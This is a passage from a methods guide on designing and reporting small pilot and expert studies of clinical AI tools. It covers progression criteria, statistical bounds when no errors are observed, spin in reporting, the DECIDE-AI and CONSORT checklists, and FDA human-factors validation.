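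*Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding* (Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study in which parents of children in intensive care questioned a chatbot for ten minutes. The lead investigator had given the chatbot the child's latest notes, test results and medication. Of 25 parents screened, 16 were eligible, and 14 of those took part (88%, with an interval of 64% to 97%). After each conversation, the investigator went through the transcript with the parent to correct any errors.

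The most useful findings for planning a trial were practical. The investigator had to enter each child's data by hand, which would be impossible on a large scale. The chatbot's supplier deleted all data after 30 days to comply with privacy rules, so the team had timing data for only 8 of the 14 conversations and lost some of the parents' ratings. Nurses were less comfortable than physicians with parents using the tool at the bedside (4 versus 5 on a six-point scale).

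Hunter and colleagues judged feasibility by four criteria: parents' engagement and satisfaction, staff opinions, accuracy and safety, and recruitment. They conclude that the chatbot met all four, but they set no numerical cutoffs for failure in their methods. If 60% of parents had enrolled instead of 88%, readers could not tell whether the team would have gone ahead.

### Go, amend or stop

Teams avoid this problem by fixing progression criteria before they start. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) describes a traffic-light version. Green means the trial can go ahead, amber means it can go ahead after changes, and red means it has problems nobody can fix. The paper is about internal pilots, the first phase of a trial, whose data count towards its final result, but researchers also use the scheme for separate pilots.

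Suppose a team wants to run a trial in which medical students practise with a virtual patient four times. The team invites 72 students to a pilot, and 40 enrol. The results in the table are invented, but most of the thresholds come from real studies. The enrolment and attendance thresholds follow *Supervised and self-directed technology-based dual-task exercise training programme for older adults*, the protocol for a study of an exercise app. The questionnaire thresholds follow *Pain management training for people with persistent pain and their informal carers*, a feasibility trial in England.

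| Measure | Go | Amend | Stop | Pilot result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited students who enrol | 50% or more | 30–49% | Under 30% | 40 of 72 (56%): go |
| Students who finish all four sessions | 80% or more | 50–79% | Under 50% | 30 of 40 (75%): amend |
| Sessions without a technical failure | 95% or more | 85–94% | Under 85% | 126 of 138 (91%): amend |
| Students who return the final questionnaire | Over 85% | 70–85% | Under 70% | 36 of 40 (90%): go |

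The team should amend its plan, and its next step is to check whether the two amber results are connected. If the logs show that speech recognition kept failing on the campus wireless network, and most of the students who gave up did so right after a failed session, a room with a wired connection might solve both problems. But the team would only be guessing that this would work. *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* recommends considering a second pilot when researchers propose a change they had not foreseen.

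The thresholds are more precise than the data can support. With 30 of 40 students finishing, the 95% interval runs from 60% to 86%, so the true rate could be well inside the green zone. Even if 85% of all students would finish, about one in seven pilots with 40 students would fall short of the 80% threshold by chance. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* (Mellor, Albury and colleagues, 2023) therefore advises teams to treat the criteria as guidelines, not rules, and to consider them together. It also separates "can we?" from "will we?", because a feasible trial may still not happen if there is no money for it or a better treatment has appeared.

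Avery and colleagues give an example of flexible use. The By-Band-Sleeve trial, which compared operations for severe obesity, expected 60% of referred patients to be eligible and 30% of those to agree to randomisation at first, rising to 50% after 18 months. In the pilot phase 74% were eligible, but fewer agreed than expected. The team recalculated with 20% agreeing at first and 45% later, and the trial went ahead. *A tutorial on pilot studies* (Thabane, Ma and colleagues, 2010) includes another outcome that may be useful for AI systems, which is to continue without changes but monitor closely. This would suit a system whose supplier may update the model during the trial.

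Most pilots have not had progression criteria. Mbuagbaw, Kosa and colleagues (2019), in *The reporting of progression criteria in protocols of pilot trials*, found them in only 45 of 227 protocols (20%) published from 2013 to 2017. They are more common in funding applications. According to *Inclusion of progression criteria in external randomised pilot trials*, 51% of outline applications and 73% of full applications to a British funding programme between 2017 and 2019 included them.

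Researchers don't always follow the criteria they set. Mellor, Eddy and colleagues (2021), in *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial*, examined 160 publications that stated criteria, and only 28% gave a reason for any of them. Researchers intended to go on to a full trial after 30 of 37 completed pilots, although only 17 had met all their criteria. Some of the other teams probably had good plans for fixing the problems, but others may have wanted to run the trial whatever the pilot showed, and readers can't easily tell which.

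### What a breakdown proves, and what a success proves

A single breakdown can prove that a design fails in a particular setting. After losing their data once, Hunter and colleagues knew that a trial could not rely on that supplier's storage, because the same rule would delete the data every time. One failure was enough because they knew its cause. If a session crashes for an unknown reason, the team learns only that crashes happen, and needs many more sessions to estimate how often.

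Successes in a small study show only that success is possible. The 100 patients who finished a conversation with AMIE show that patients can do so, at least in this clinic, with a physician watching and staff helping them log in. Brodeur and colleagues enrolled only patients with a laptop or desktop computer, because supervision required screen sharing. More than half of the clinic's urgent care appointments were with people over 60, while about half of the participants were under 50. Older patients often needed longer conversations, partly because they typed slowly.

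The way small studies choose participants strengthens this asymmetry. Volunteers tend to be more motivated and better supported than later users, so if they can't manage a system, others probably won't either, but others may still struggle with a system that volunteers manage easily. Avery and colleagues warn that teams often pilot a trial at their own hospitals or at enthusiastic ones, and then overestimate how many patients other hospitals will recruit. They mention a lung surgery trial that chose five pilot centres with different amounts of research experience.

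### Seven approvals out of seven

All seven clinicians who tried the virtual cancer patient said they would have welcomed it as students. If the seven were a random sample of similar clinicians, and a proportion p of that group would say this, the chance that all seven would say it is p^7, which is 48% when p is 90% and 21% when p is 80%. Seven approvals are therefore unsurprising even if a fifth of similar clinicians would disagree.

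The lowest approval rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which all seven experts would approve only 5% of the time. That rate is the seventh root of 0.05, or about 65%, and is called a one-sided 95% lower bound. So the data are compatible with a third of similar experts not wanting the simulator. The true approval rate could be even lower than 65%, because the seven were not a random sample and were talking to the people who had built the simulator.

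If a system fails in a proportion f of sessions, the chance that n independent sessions all go well is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate when no session fails. For larger studies, this limit is about 3/n.

| Sessions, none with a failure | Failure rate still compatible with the result | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions |
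|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 7% |
| 14 | 19% | 13% |
| 30 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

### No failures is weak evidence of safety

Hunter and colleagues held 14 conversations with the chatbot. Two reviewers checked all 1,225 of its sentences, and a third settled disagreements. They found eight minor errors and none that they thought likely to confuse or harm a parent. But the table shows that finding no serious error in 14 conversations is compatible with a serious error in 19% of all such conversations.

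The large number of sentences does not help. If errors were independent from one sentence to the next, the bound would be 0.24% of sentences, but an average conversation had about 88 sentences, so at that rate 19% of conversations would still contain at least one serious error. Errors also tend to cluster, since one wrong entry in the child's data could affect many answers.

In the Boston clinic, the supervising physicians could stop a conversation if someone was in immediate danger, if it was causing the patient serious distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They stopped none, but they stepped in verbally three times, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 43 conversations in a clinic with 1,452 urgent appointments. Each of the two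 models had only about 50 conversations, so the rate for either one could be as high as 6%.

These bounds cover only conversations like those in the study. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. AMIE therefore never had to recognise a real emergency, which is arguably its most important safety task. The patients also knew that someone was watching and may have behaved differently. Brodeur and colleagues discuss these limits but still write that the study "establishes" that such conversations before urgent care visits are safe and feasible. The evidence supports the claim of feasibility in this clinic. On safety, it shows only that no problem serious enough to stop a conversation arose in 100 closely supervised ones.

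Measuring a rate of harm takes a much larger sample than a small formative study has. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that advised clinicians in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them, with an interval of 6.5% to 9.3%. In 67 cases the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. If the physicians had reviewed only 14 of those records, they would have had about a one in three chance of finding no harmful advice.

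NCCIH lists assessing safety among the misuses of pilot studies. A pilot can reveal a danger if someone dies or serious problems keep recurring, but researchers can't conclude from an absence of problems that a treatment is safe. Small studies should still record every incident, because one well-described error can show developers what to repair, but a record without incidents should not be used as a reason to remove the supervisor.

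### Why a pilot's effect estimate is a poor guide

Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's diagnoses with the clinicians'. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients, and physicians who did not know the source rated the lists from AMIE and the clinicians about equally. This comparison can't show that AMIE improves care, because the clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and could examine the patient, and nobody knows how the same appointments would have gone without AMIE. Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), states that without a controlled comparison the study does not support quantitative claims about efficacy.

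Adding a small comparison group would not solve the problem. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, examines the use of the difference between two small groups to guide the main trial. Researchers usually want this difference to decide how many participants the trial needs or whether to run it at all.

Sim argues that a pilot's result is the wrong basis for choosing the number of participants in the later trial. The trial should be large enough to detect the minimum important difference, which is the smallest effect worth finding and is mainly a matter of judgement. A pilot can at best indicate the effect that researchers may find. If medical schools would buy a simulator only if it raised students' communication scores by at least five points, the trial has to be able to detect a five-point gain, whether the pilot showed a gain of two points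 or twelve.

A pilot's estimate of the effect is relevant to deciding whether to run the main trial, but it is too imprecise to settle the decision. Sim reports a simulation by Westlund and Stuart, who assumed that a standardised effect of 0.25 was worth having and that researchers would run the main trial whenever the pilot's estimate exceeded 0.25. They simulated 100,000 pilots for each true effect. According to a reader's comment under the blog post *The purpose of a pilot study is to demonstrate the feasibility* (2018), their paper was a response to grant panels that read too much into effects from tiny pilots.

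| True standardised effect | Pilots that lead to a main trial | Average estimate in those pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 97% | 0.82 |

At that rate, 19% of useless interventions would go on to a full trial, and 19% of interventions with a true effect of 0.5, twice the smallest effect worth having, would be dropped. Westlund and Stuart's percentages fit pilots with about 50 participants in total, and the last column is calculated for that size. Most expert studies of AI systems are much smaller, so their estimates would be wrong more often.

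The last column also shows why studies selected in this way overstate effects. A pilot's estimate is the true effect plus or minus chance error. If researchers continue only when the estimate is high, they mostly keep pilots in which chance raised the estimate. A useless intervention can pass only when this happens, so the useless interventions that pass appear to have an effect of 0.41 on average.

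Sim adds that the main trial will tend to be too small if researchers use the same pilot estimate to decide whether to run the trial and to choose its size. If the true effect is 0.5, the average estimate from pilots that pass is 0.60. A trial planned to detect 0.60 with the usual 80% power would have about 44 people per group and only about 65% power to detect the true effect. A trial planned around the minimum important difference of 0.25 would need about 250 people per group.

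Using the confidence interval instead of the estimate creates other problems. If researchers require the whole interval to lie above the minimum important difference, hardly any small pilot will pass. Some require only that the interval include this difference, but then a smaller pilot can be more likely to pass because its interval is wider. Sim describes a pilot of splints for 12 stroke survivors, where researchers considered a main trial justified because the intervals for four outcomes included the improvement they hoped for. Three of those intervals also included a very wide range of smaller effects.

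Hunter and colleagues avoided the worst of these mistakes when they planned their trial. Its main outcome is the Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend something (9 or 10 out of 10) minus the percentage who give it 6 or less. The chatbot scored 57 in the pilot, and the team assumed ordinary health websites would score 0, but they planned the trial to detect a difference of 30 points rather than 57. They used the pilot to estimate how much ratings vary, which Sim accepts if researchers add a safety margin, and calculated a sample size of 54 parents per group.

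Even that number may be too low, because no parent in the pilot gave a low rating, so the ratings varied little. If the comparison group's ratings were evenly split between high, middling and low, the trial would need about 85 per group. The team acknowledges that it had little information about the comparison group.

### The case for using the estimate anyway

Sim concedes that it is normally unwise to ignore information. A team that has compared two groups will look at the result, and if the AI group did far worse, it would be odd for that to have no influence on what happened next. A pilot estimate is weak evidence, but it still has some value when a main trial would cost millions and there is little other evidence. Sim objects to using the estimate alone in a formal decision, but he makes an exception for methods that combine it with solid earlier evidence.

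Bayesian statistics provides such a method. Researchers first use earlier studies to estimate the effect and how uncertain that estimate is. They then combine this estimate with the pilot's result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose earlier trials of similar simulators suggest an effect of about 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a pilot with 50 people finds 0.5. The combined estimate is about 0.23, which is higher than the earlier trials suggested but less than half of what the pilot found.

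Wilson, Wason and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions*, extend this to the decision whether to go on to a trial. Researchers state how bad each mistake would be, such as running an expensive trial of something useless or abandoning something that works, and choose the option with the smallest expected loss. This is more sensible than a fixed cut-off because a cheap trial of a promising system can be worth running even if it will probably fail.

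A starting belief is hard to choose for a new AI system because good evidence on similar systems is often missing or concerns older models. Developers may rely on their own hopes instead, and with only a handful of participants, the result will mostly reflect those hopes. A team can reduce this problem by repeating the calculation with a sceptical starting belief and treating the decision as unsettled if it changes.

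## How should the findings be reported?

Even a careful small study can mislead people if the report makes it seem to show more than it does, which is called spin. For example, researchers may present a feasibility study as evidence of benefit, or the opinions of seven people as the views of clinicians in general.

### How common spin is

*Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (Chung, Grant and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 self-described pilot or feasibility studies of hip and knee replacement published from 2017 to 2023. It found at least one of three kinds of spin in 130 of them (88.4%).

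| Kind of spin | Anywhere in the paper | Abstract | Discussion | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing effectiveness or possible benefits instead of feasibility | 81.6% | 56.5% | 68.7% | 47.6% |
| Focusing on statistical significance instead of feasibility | 60.5% | 45.6% | 46.9% | 15.0% |
| Presenting non-significant or unfavourable results as feasible or effective | 27.2% | 8.8% | 22.5% | 8.2% |
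| At least one of these | 88.4% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 56.5% |

Spin was more common in abstracts than in conclusions, which is unfortunate because many people read only the abstract. Of the 40 studies with 21 or fewer participants, which is the size of most expert sessions, 33 contained spin.

These figures come from one surgical field, and the sample was not chosen to include AI. Only 52 of the 147 studies were randomised trials, and the rest included cohort studies and surveys. Chung and colleagues consider their definition of spin narrower than others, but they counted any paper with a single instance. Some researchers also use the word "pilot" for any small study, including one meant to test whether a treatment works. The reviewers would have counted their discussion of effectiveness as spin, so part of the 88.4% probably comes from studies mislabelled as pilots. Rates also vary a lot between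 fields, and Chung and colleagues cite an earlier review with figures from 9.7% to 100%. The closest evidence they cite for AI is a review of 62 papers on machine-learning models in oncology, 56% of which used leading terms to describe their results.

Spin was more common in studies with private funding (22 of 23) than in those funded by non-profit organisations (16 of 21). Chung and colleagues don't treat this as an established association, and their confidence intervals make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they match a calculation that uses all 147 papers instead of the 23 or 21 in each group. Recalculated with the group sizes, the intervals are about 79% to 99% for private funding and 55% to 89% for non-profit funding, so they overlap.

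Anyone who needs a grant for the next stage of research also has a reason to describe the current stage as promising. Chung and colleagues cite interviews in which researchers said that pilots labelled "successful" were more likely to lead to a larger trial, while less favourable ones were usually abandoned.

### The DECIDE-AI checklist

Reporting guidelines make this harder by listing what a paper has to contain. The most relevant is DECIDE-AI, which covers the first small studies of AI in patient care. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries, including clinicians, engineers, regulators and patient representatives. The experts rated proposed items in two rounds of surveys, then a group of 16 voted on each item, with 80% needed for inclusion. The final list has 17 items specific to AI and 10 generic ones, such as the objectives, ethics approval, statistical methods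 and conflicts of interest.

A laboratory session with experts is outside its scope because no patient's care depends on the session, but most of the AI-specific items still have an obvious equivalent. The middle column of the table groups these items by topic, and the last column gives a suggested adaptation.

| Topic | What to report in a live clinical study | Equivalent for an expert session |
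|---|---|---|
| The system | Version, type of algorithm, training data and earlier performance; the inputs, including missing or poor data; the outputs as users saw them | The same, and whether participants met live output or a script |
| Users | How the team recruited them and decided on the number; what training they had; their experience | The same, and whether they are target users or know the developers |
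| Setting | Where and when people used the system, and who made the final decision | The task, the equipment, the length of the session and who ran it |
| Changes | Each change during the study, its timing and reason, and any difference in results afterwards | The same |
| Disagreement | When and why users departed from the system's advice, and whether the advice changed their minds | Which outputs the experts thought were wrong, and whether they agreed with each other |
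| Errors and harm | How the team defined and looked for errors; their rate, causes and possible effect on patients; any harm | The same for errors, with the harm each could do in real use |
| Usability | Results from a recognised method, and how performance changed with practice | The same, though one short session says little about practice |
| Intended use | Whether the results support it | Whether the results justify a test with target users |

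The description of the system should match what participants used. Hauck and colleagues name the language model in their virtual patient, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, but the clinicians never talked to it. A reader who saw only the technical description could easily think they had.

The version that participants tested can also go out of date within a single paper. *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that turns the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, into complete sentences. Four people with aphasia rated a prototype that used a model called Mixtral 8x7B. The team then compared 12 smaller models to find a faster one, and Qwen2.5:3B performed best. If the next prototype uses that model, the ratings will describe an earlier system. Because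 the paper names both models, readers can tell which one the participants rated.

The item on changes also applies to the study of Google's AMIE chatbot. The team replaced the underlying model, so readers need separate results from before and after the change.

Researchers don't need to have studied everything on the checklist. If they did not measure how users improved with practice, for example, Vasey and colleagues ask them to say so and explain why. This makes the checklist manageable for a small team, and a short statement of what was not done is often more useful to readers than another average.

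A study can follow the DECIDE-AI checklist and still be poorly designed. For example, a team could report a badly chosen sample in full detail. The EQUATOR Network, which lists DECIDE-AI in its catalogue of reporting guidelines, warns that such guidelines are not tools for designing studies or judging their quality. Vasey and colleagues wrote in 2022 that DECIDE-AI's effect on reporting quality still had to be assessed, although they cited evidence that checklists such as CONSORT have improved it.

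### Comparison groups, changes and trust

Three topics led to a lot of debate while DECIDE-AI was being written, and all three come up in expert studies.

Vasey and colleagues made a comparison group optional for early studies, although most of the studies they had found in the literature included one, usually the same clinicians working without the AI. Early studies mainly look at things such as safety and how people use the system. They are usually too small to show a difference in effectiveness, because results vary between users as well as between patients. Vasey and colleagues think a comparison can still help with planning a trial, for example by indicating the possible size of the effect. That is a fairly weak reason, since small comparisons estimate effects badly. Vasey and colleagues also note that existing data on unassisted care can often supply the same information.

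Opinions were also mixed about changing the system during a study. In a comparative trial, an unplanned change can make the result impossible to interpret, because nobody knows which version caused it. An early study isn't meant to settle whether the system is effective, so Vasey and colleagues accept changes that are safe and openly reported. They argue that a few rounds of redesign make it more likely that the later trial will test a version people want to use. However, results from before and after a change can't simply be combined.

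The group left out an item on trust, although it thought trust was important. Users' trust in a system changes as they gain experience with it, and this affects how often they follow its advice. Knowing when trust has settled would help a team planning a trial decide how much training to give and when to start collecting data. But there is no generally accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI, and the group could not agree on an item without one. It left out interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a system gave an output, partly for the same reason. Vasey and colleagues point out that a consensus process tends to be conservative, because only widely accepted ideas get enough votes.

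A team can ask experts about trust, but it should report the exact question and not treat the answers as a measurement on an established scale. Recording what the experts did is probably more informative. If a pathologist accepts nine suggested measurements without checking them, that is better evidence about trust than a rating of 4 out of 5.

### What the CONSORT extension adds

The 2016 CONSORT extension by Eldridge and colleagues covers pilot trials in general and does not mention AI systems. It is stricter than DECIDE-AI about what researchers may conclude from small samples.

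Researchers have to give a reason for the number of participants. Eldridge and colleagues discuss a study of patients with lung disease whose team aimed for 120 people because it felt this would be enough to learn about the practicalities. They accept this reason but would have preferred one based on the expected recruitment rate and how precisely the team needed to know it. Expert studies rarely give any reason. Hauck and colleagues, for example, do not explain why they had seven clinicians. "Seven clinicians were available in the study period" would be an honest explanation. A better one would add what seven people can reveal, for example that they have a 92% chance of finding a problem that each person has a 30% chance of running into.

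If researchers set progression criteria, they should report them along with the results, including any criteria they missed. One example in the extension is a pilot of a training programme for family doctors in Canada. The team had decided beforehand that at least half of the medical groups it contacted should take part, but only 24% did. It reported this, admitted that it had probably been too confident, and argued that the full trial was still feasible with changes. Because the team published the original threshold, readers can judge that argument for themselves.

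Eldridge and colleagues advise against formal tests of effectiveness because a pilot is usually too small to support them. If a team reports outcomes such as symptoms or test scores, it should normally give estimates with 95% confidence intervals and no p-values. The exception is a hypothesis that the pilot has enough participants to test, such as an effect on an intermediate measure like blood oxygen. A team that runs an underpowered test anyway should treat it as secondary and warn readers that it is underpowered.

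Intervals are also useful for feasibility results, especially when every attempt succeeds. In another of their examples, surgeons successfully implanted a new type of stent in all 30 patients, and the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 89% to 100%. For seven out of seven, the interval would start at about 65%, so "100% of experts" is a poor way to report a result from seven people.

A pilot report should also end by stating whether the full trial will go ahead as planned, go ahead with changes, or not go ahead. An expert study can do the same for its next step. Hauck and colleagues do this well by listing the changes they will make before testing the system with medical students.

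The CONSORT extension formally covers only randomised pilot trials, so it excludes nearly all expert sessions. But Eldridge and colleagues write that much of it might apply to non-randomised studies or could be adapted to them. The items on sample size, progression criteria, confidence intervals, remaining uncertainty and next steps carry over easily. The items on random allocation mostly don't apply, although a team that shows each expert two versions should report how it decided the order.

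### Other guidelines that cover part of the gap

In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI in a search up to February 2026. Most were meant for research rather than everyday clinical use, and they varied widely in structure and scope. A team testing a prototype with seven experts therefore has to put together its own set of guidelines.

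Two recent papers show how reporting guidelines can be used. Al-Tamimi and colleagues followed COREQ, a checklist for interviews and focus groups, when they reported what people with aphasia and health professionals thought of their app. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used CHART, a 2025 guideline for studies of health advice from chatbots, to report how good the system's answers were. It recommends DECIDE-AI for later studies in real clinics, but names no guideline for its own short usability session with five physicians.

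An expert study could reasonably combine DECIDE-AI for the system and its users, CONSORT for the numbers, COREQ for the interviews and, if the system is a chatbot, CHART for the quality of its answers.

Ethics approval is easy to overlook in these sessions because the experts are colleagues rather than patients. After long discussion, the DECIDE-AI group decided that users are study participants, since researchers collect data about them. Eldridge and colleagues added an item on ethics approval for pilot trials. Li and colleagues report that they had neither formal approval nor an exemption for the part of their study that involved physicians, though they had told the physicians in the usability session that the data would be published.

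### One study's wording

Hauck and colleagues are careful in much of their paper. They call the study formative in the title and exploratory in the abstract, and they report only descriptive statistics. They write that seven participants are too few for broader statistical generalisation, that the two scripts differed in wording and voice, and that the scripts limited the fluid conversation that language models are good at.

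In the discussion, they are less careful and write that the clinicians' approval "confirms" that combining language models for fluid dialogue with real-time animation "addresses a core educational need". But the seven clinicians had only listened to recordings. Even if they had talked to the live system, their saying that they would have welcomed it as students would show only that the idea interested them. Whether it meets an educational need depends on whether students learn from it, which nobody has tested yet.

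They also write that the difference between the two faces had a "negligible impact" on overall perception. They could accurately have said that the ratings hardly differed and that the study can't show why.

A third phrase is "exceptionally high acceptance" of the generative AI training concept. All seven clinicians approved, but seven people are too few to justify "exceptionally", and they had seen only a demonstration. A supported version would be "After a scripted demonstration, all seven clinicians said they would have welcomed such a system during their training."

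None of this is unusual, and the limitations section comes right after these sentences, so anyone who reads the whole paper can correct for them. But people quote single sentences, and a word like "confirms" tends to end up in grant applications and press releases, usually without the limitations.

### Papers that limit their claims

Jesus and colleagues are much stricter about the language-model assistant in their glaucoma platform, which they did not evaluate. They write in the results that "no effectiveness claim is made for the AI module", and they say much the same in the abstract, methods, discussion and conclusions, so it is hard to miss. They also warn against reading the 737 recorded sessions as a measure of how much patients used the platform, because 20 of its 95 registered accounts were for development and testing and only 30 belonged to patients in the pilot.

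Jesus and colleagues do slip once. The 18 patients who completed the SUS gave an average score of 77.9, and the four ophthalmologists gave 86.3. Jesus and colleagues take the lack of a statistically significant difference to suggest "broadly comparable perceived usability", although they add that the small number of ophthalmologists limits the inference. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from their figures, runs from patients scoring roughly 6 points higher to ophthalmologists scoring roughly 23 points higher, which is too wide to show whether the two groups' opinions are comparable.

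The five physicians in the influenza study by Li and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes asking the system about medicines for children with flu. Their average SUS score was 96.5 out of 100, and all five gave the system full marks for usefulness. Li and colleagues report this cautiously, as high perceived usability during brief use, and write that the findings "do not establish workflow efficiency or effects on clinical decisions". They did no significance test because the sample was so small. Four physicians said they had found both the publication behind an answer and the exact passage, and Li and colleagues label this as self-reported because nobody checked.

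Another part of the same paper shows why this caution was justified. Three specialists, who did not know which system had written which answer, rated the accuracy of the system's answers to 80 set questions at 3.05 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.02 for the same language model without the added database. The physicians in the usability session asked their own questions, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, publishing only the usability session would have made the system look much better.

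A confidence interval would not have corrected that impression. The five scores were so similar that the interval for the average is only 93 to 100, even though 15 minutes may have been too short to find the system's faults.

Al-Tamimi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that their prototype "was considered acceptable to patients". The patients were four people with aphasia, recruited through the researchers' contacts and support groups, and the trial conversation was about booking a holiday, with eight questions programmed in advance. Their average SUS score was 75, with an interval of about 60 to 90. The abstract gives the numbers and mentions that clinicians were more cautious about the benefits, but the conclusion doesn't say how few patients there were. Writing "four patients" there would have fixed most of the problem.

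### Sentences the evidence supports

The overstated sentences in the next table are invented, though some resemble published ones. The supported versions use results from the virtual cancer patient and the chatbot for parents of children in intensive care.

| Claim about | Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | The simulator has good usability. | Seven clinicians gave the set-up an average SUS score of 76 (95% interval 64 to 88). Medical students, its intended users, have not tried it. |
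| Realism | Stronger facial expressions do not make virtual patients more realistic. | Clinicians' ratings averaged 5.26 out of 7 for both faces. Six of the seven noticed no difference between the faces, so the study can't show whether a visible difference would matter. |
| Feasibility | The chatbot is feasible in intensive care. | Of 16 eligible parents, 14 took part (88%, interval 64% to 97%). An investigator entered each child's data by hand, which would not be possible in a large trial. |
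| Safety | The chatbot is safe for parents to use. | Reviewers found no error they thought likely to confuse or harm a parent in 14 supervised conversations. Such errors could still occur in up to 19% of similar conversations. |

Supported sentences are mostly in the past tense and about particular people, while overstated ones are in the present tense and about the system, so checking the tense is a quick way to find problems in a draft. It also helps to search for "confirms", "demonstrates", "validates" and "establishes", and to ask whether the study's results could have contradicted the claim. With very small groups, "four of five physicians" is better than "80% of physicians", because a percentage suggests a larger sample.

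Replacing a stronger verb with "suggests" does not always make a claim safe. "Suggests" suits Hauck and colleagues' idea that experts judge emotional realism as a whole, because the interviews give some support to it. "The results suggest that the simulator improves communication skills" would still be wrong, because the study provides no evidence about whether it does.

### A template for the limitations

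A limitations paragraph often consists of one sentence about the small sample. A more useful one says who took part, how many there were, which version they used, whether it was live, and what the study did not measure. The words in italics are placeholders:

> *Number and kind of participants*, recruited through *source*, used *system and version* for *length of time*. The participants *are or are not* the intended users. They saw *live output, selected output or a script*. *Who* ran the sessions, and *had or had not* helped to build the system. During the study, the team changed *what and when*. The study did not measure *outcomes that readers might assume it measured*.

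For the virtual patient, it might look like this:

> Seven clinicians from oncology, gynaecology, emergency care and a specialist lung centre each attended one session of about 30 minutes. No medical students, the intended users, took part. The clinicians played through two scripted scenes and did not talk to the language model. The scripts differed in wording and voice as well as in the patient's facial expression. The study did not measure how well the live system responds, whether students can use it, or whether practising with it improves how they give bad news.

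A complete version would also say how the team recruited the clinicians.

The most important limit should also appear in the abstract, because Chung and colleagues found spin in the abstracts of nearly four out of five papers. For this study, one sentence would be enough: "The clinicians saw a scripted demonstration, so the study did not test the live system or its effect on learning."

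## What evidence should come before wider deployment?

A session with a few experts doesn't show how often a system goes wrong, how people use it when the decisions are real, or whether it does any good. Later stages of testing can answer these questions. AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, went through most of these stages in 2024 and 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built and introduced the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of it.

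| Stage | What it adds to an expert session | Example from AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Silent evaluation | Error rates on real cases | The tool ran unseen for clinicians in the comparison group and logged the alerts it would have shown them |
| Early live evaluation | Behaviour when the stakes are real | Clinicians often ignored good advice, and replies slowed down when many people used the tool at once |
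| Comparative trial | Whether the system changes the outcome | Notes and treatment plans improved, but there was no clear fall in treatment failures |
| Monitoring after release | Rare and late failures | Even a trial with 9,691 patients was too small to measure rare harms |

### Formative and validation testing of medical devices

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability of medical devices, calls for formative evaluations during design and a summative evaluation of whether people can use the finished interface safely. The FDA calls this final test human factors validation. According to RegDesk, a regulatory software company, the FDA's figure of 15 participants is a minimum for each distinct group of users. The IEC standard gives no number.

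The FDA revised this guidance in 2026. Research Collective's *Revised human factors guidance* lists three changes: new definitions, a new section on documentation, and the removal of an appendix with a model report. None of these concerns the number of participants, so the figure of 15 still appears to apply. If a hospital chatbot counted as a medical device and both parents and nurses used it, the manufacturer would need 15 participants from each group.

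A formative study can't replace the validation test, even if it has 15 participants. Validation has to use the final design, while a formative study usually leads to changes that can cause new mistakes. Validation participants must be intended users with the training they would normally get, and they must work without help. In a formative session, the researcher may explain a confusing button or ask people to think aloud, which can prevent some mistakes and cause others. Validation also concentrates on critical tasks, where a mistake could seriously harm someone, and a formative session may not include them.

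Passing validation is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if all 15 participants complete a task correctly, up to 18% of similar users could still fail it. Testers therefore investigate the cause of every mistake rather than rely on the pass rate.

Since 1 August 2026, manufacturers have had FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) to help them decide how much of this evidence to submit. It describes three categories:

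- **Category 1:** a short summary is enough when a modification does not affect how people use the device. An example is a better algorithm for detecting lesions in the gut, with the same screen as before.
- **Category 2:** the manufacturer explains in writing why the agency does not need new validation results, for example because no critical task has changed.
- **Category 3:** the manufacturer submits a full report with validation results and a summary of the earlier formative work. An example is an infusion pump whose simple screen gives way to a touchscreen with new menus.

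These categories only determine what goes into the submission. At a public briefing in July, FDA staff stressed that manufacturers should consider human factors during development whether or not they submit the results. The agency's quality rules also require many manufacturers to validate their designs and review and approve later changes. The same categories apply to AI devices as to others, although one FDA official said that features such as AI keep changing what counts as a complex interface.

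Many AI systems for professionals are not medical devices, so these rules don't apply to them. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, and a simulator for medical students would not normally count as a device. Developers and buyers of such systems have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

### AI scribes

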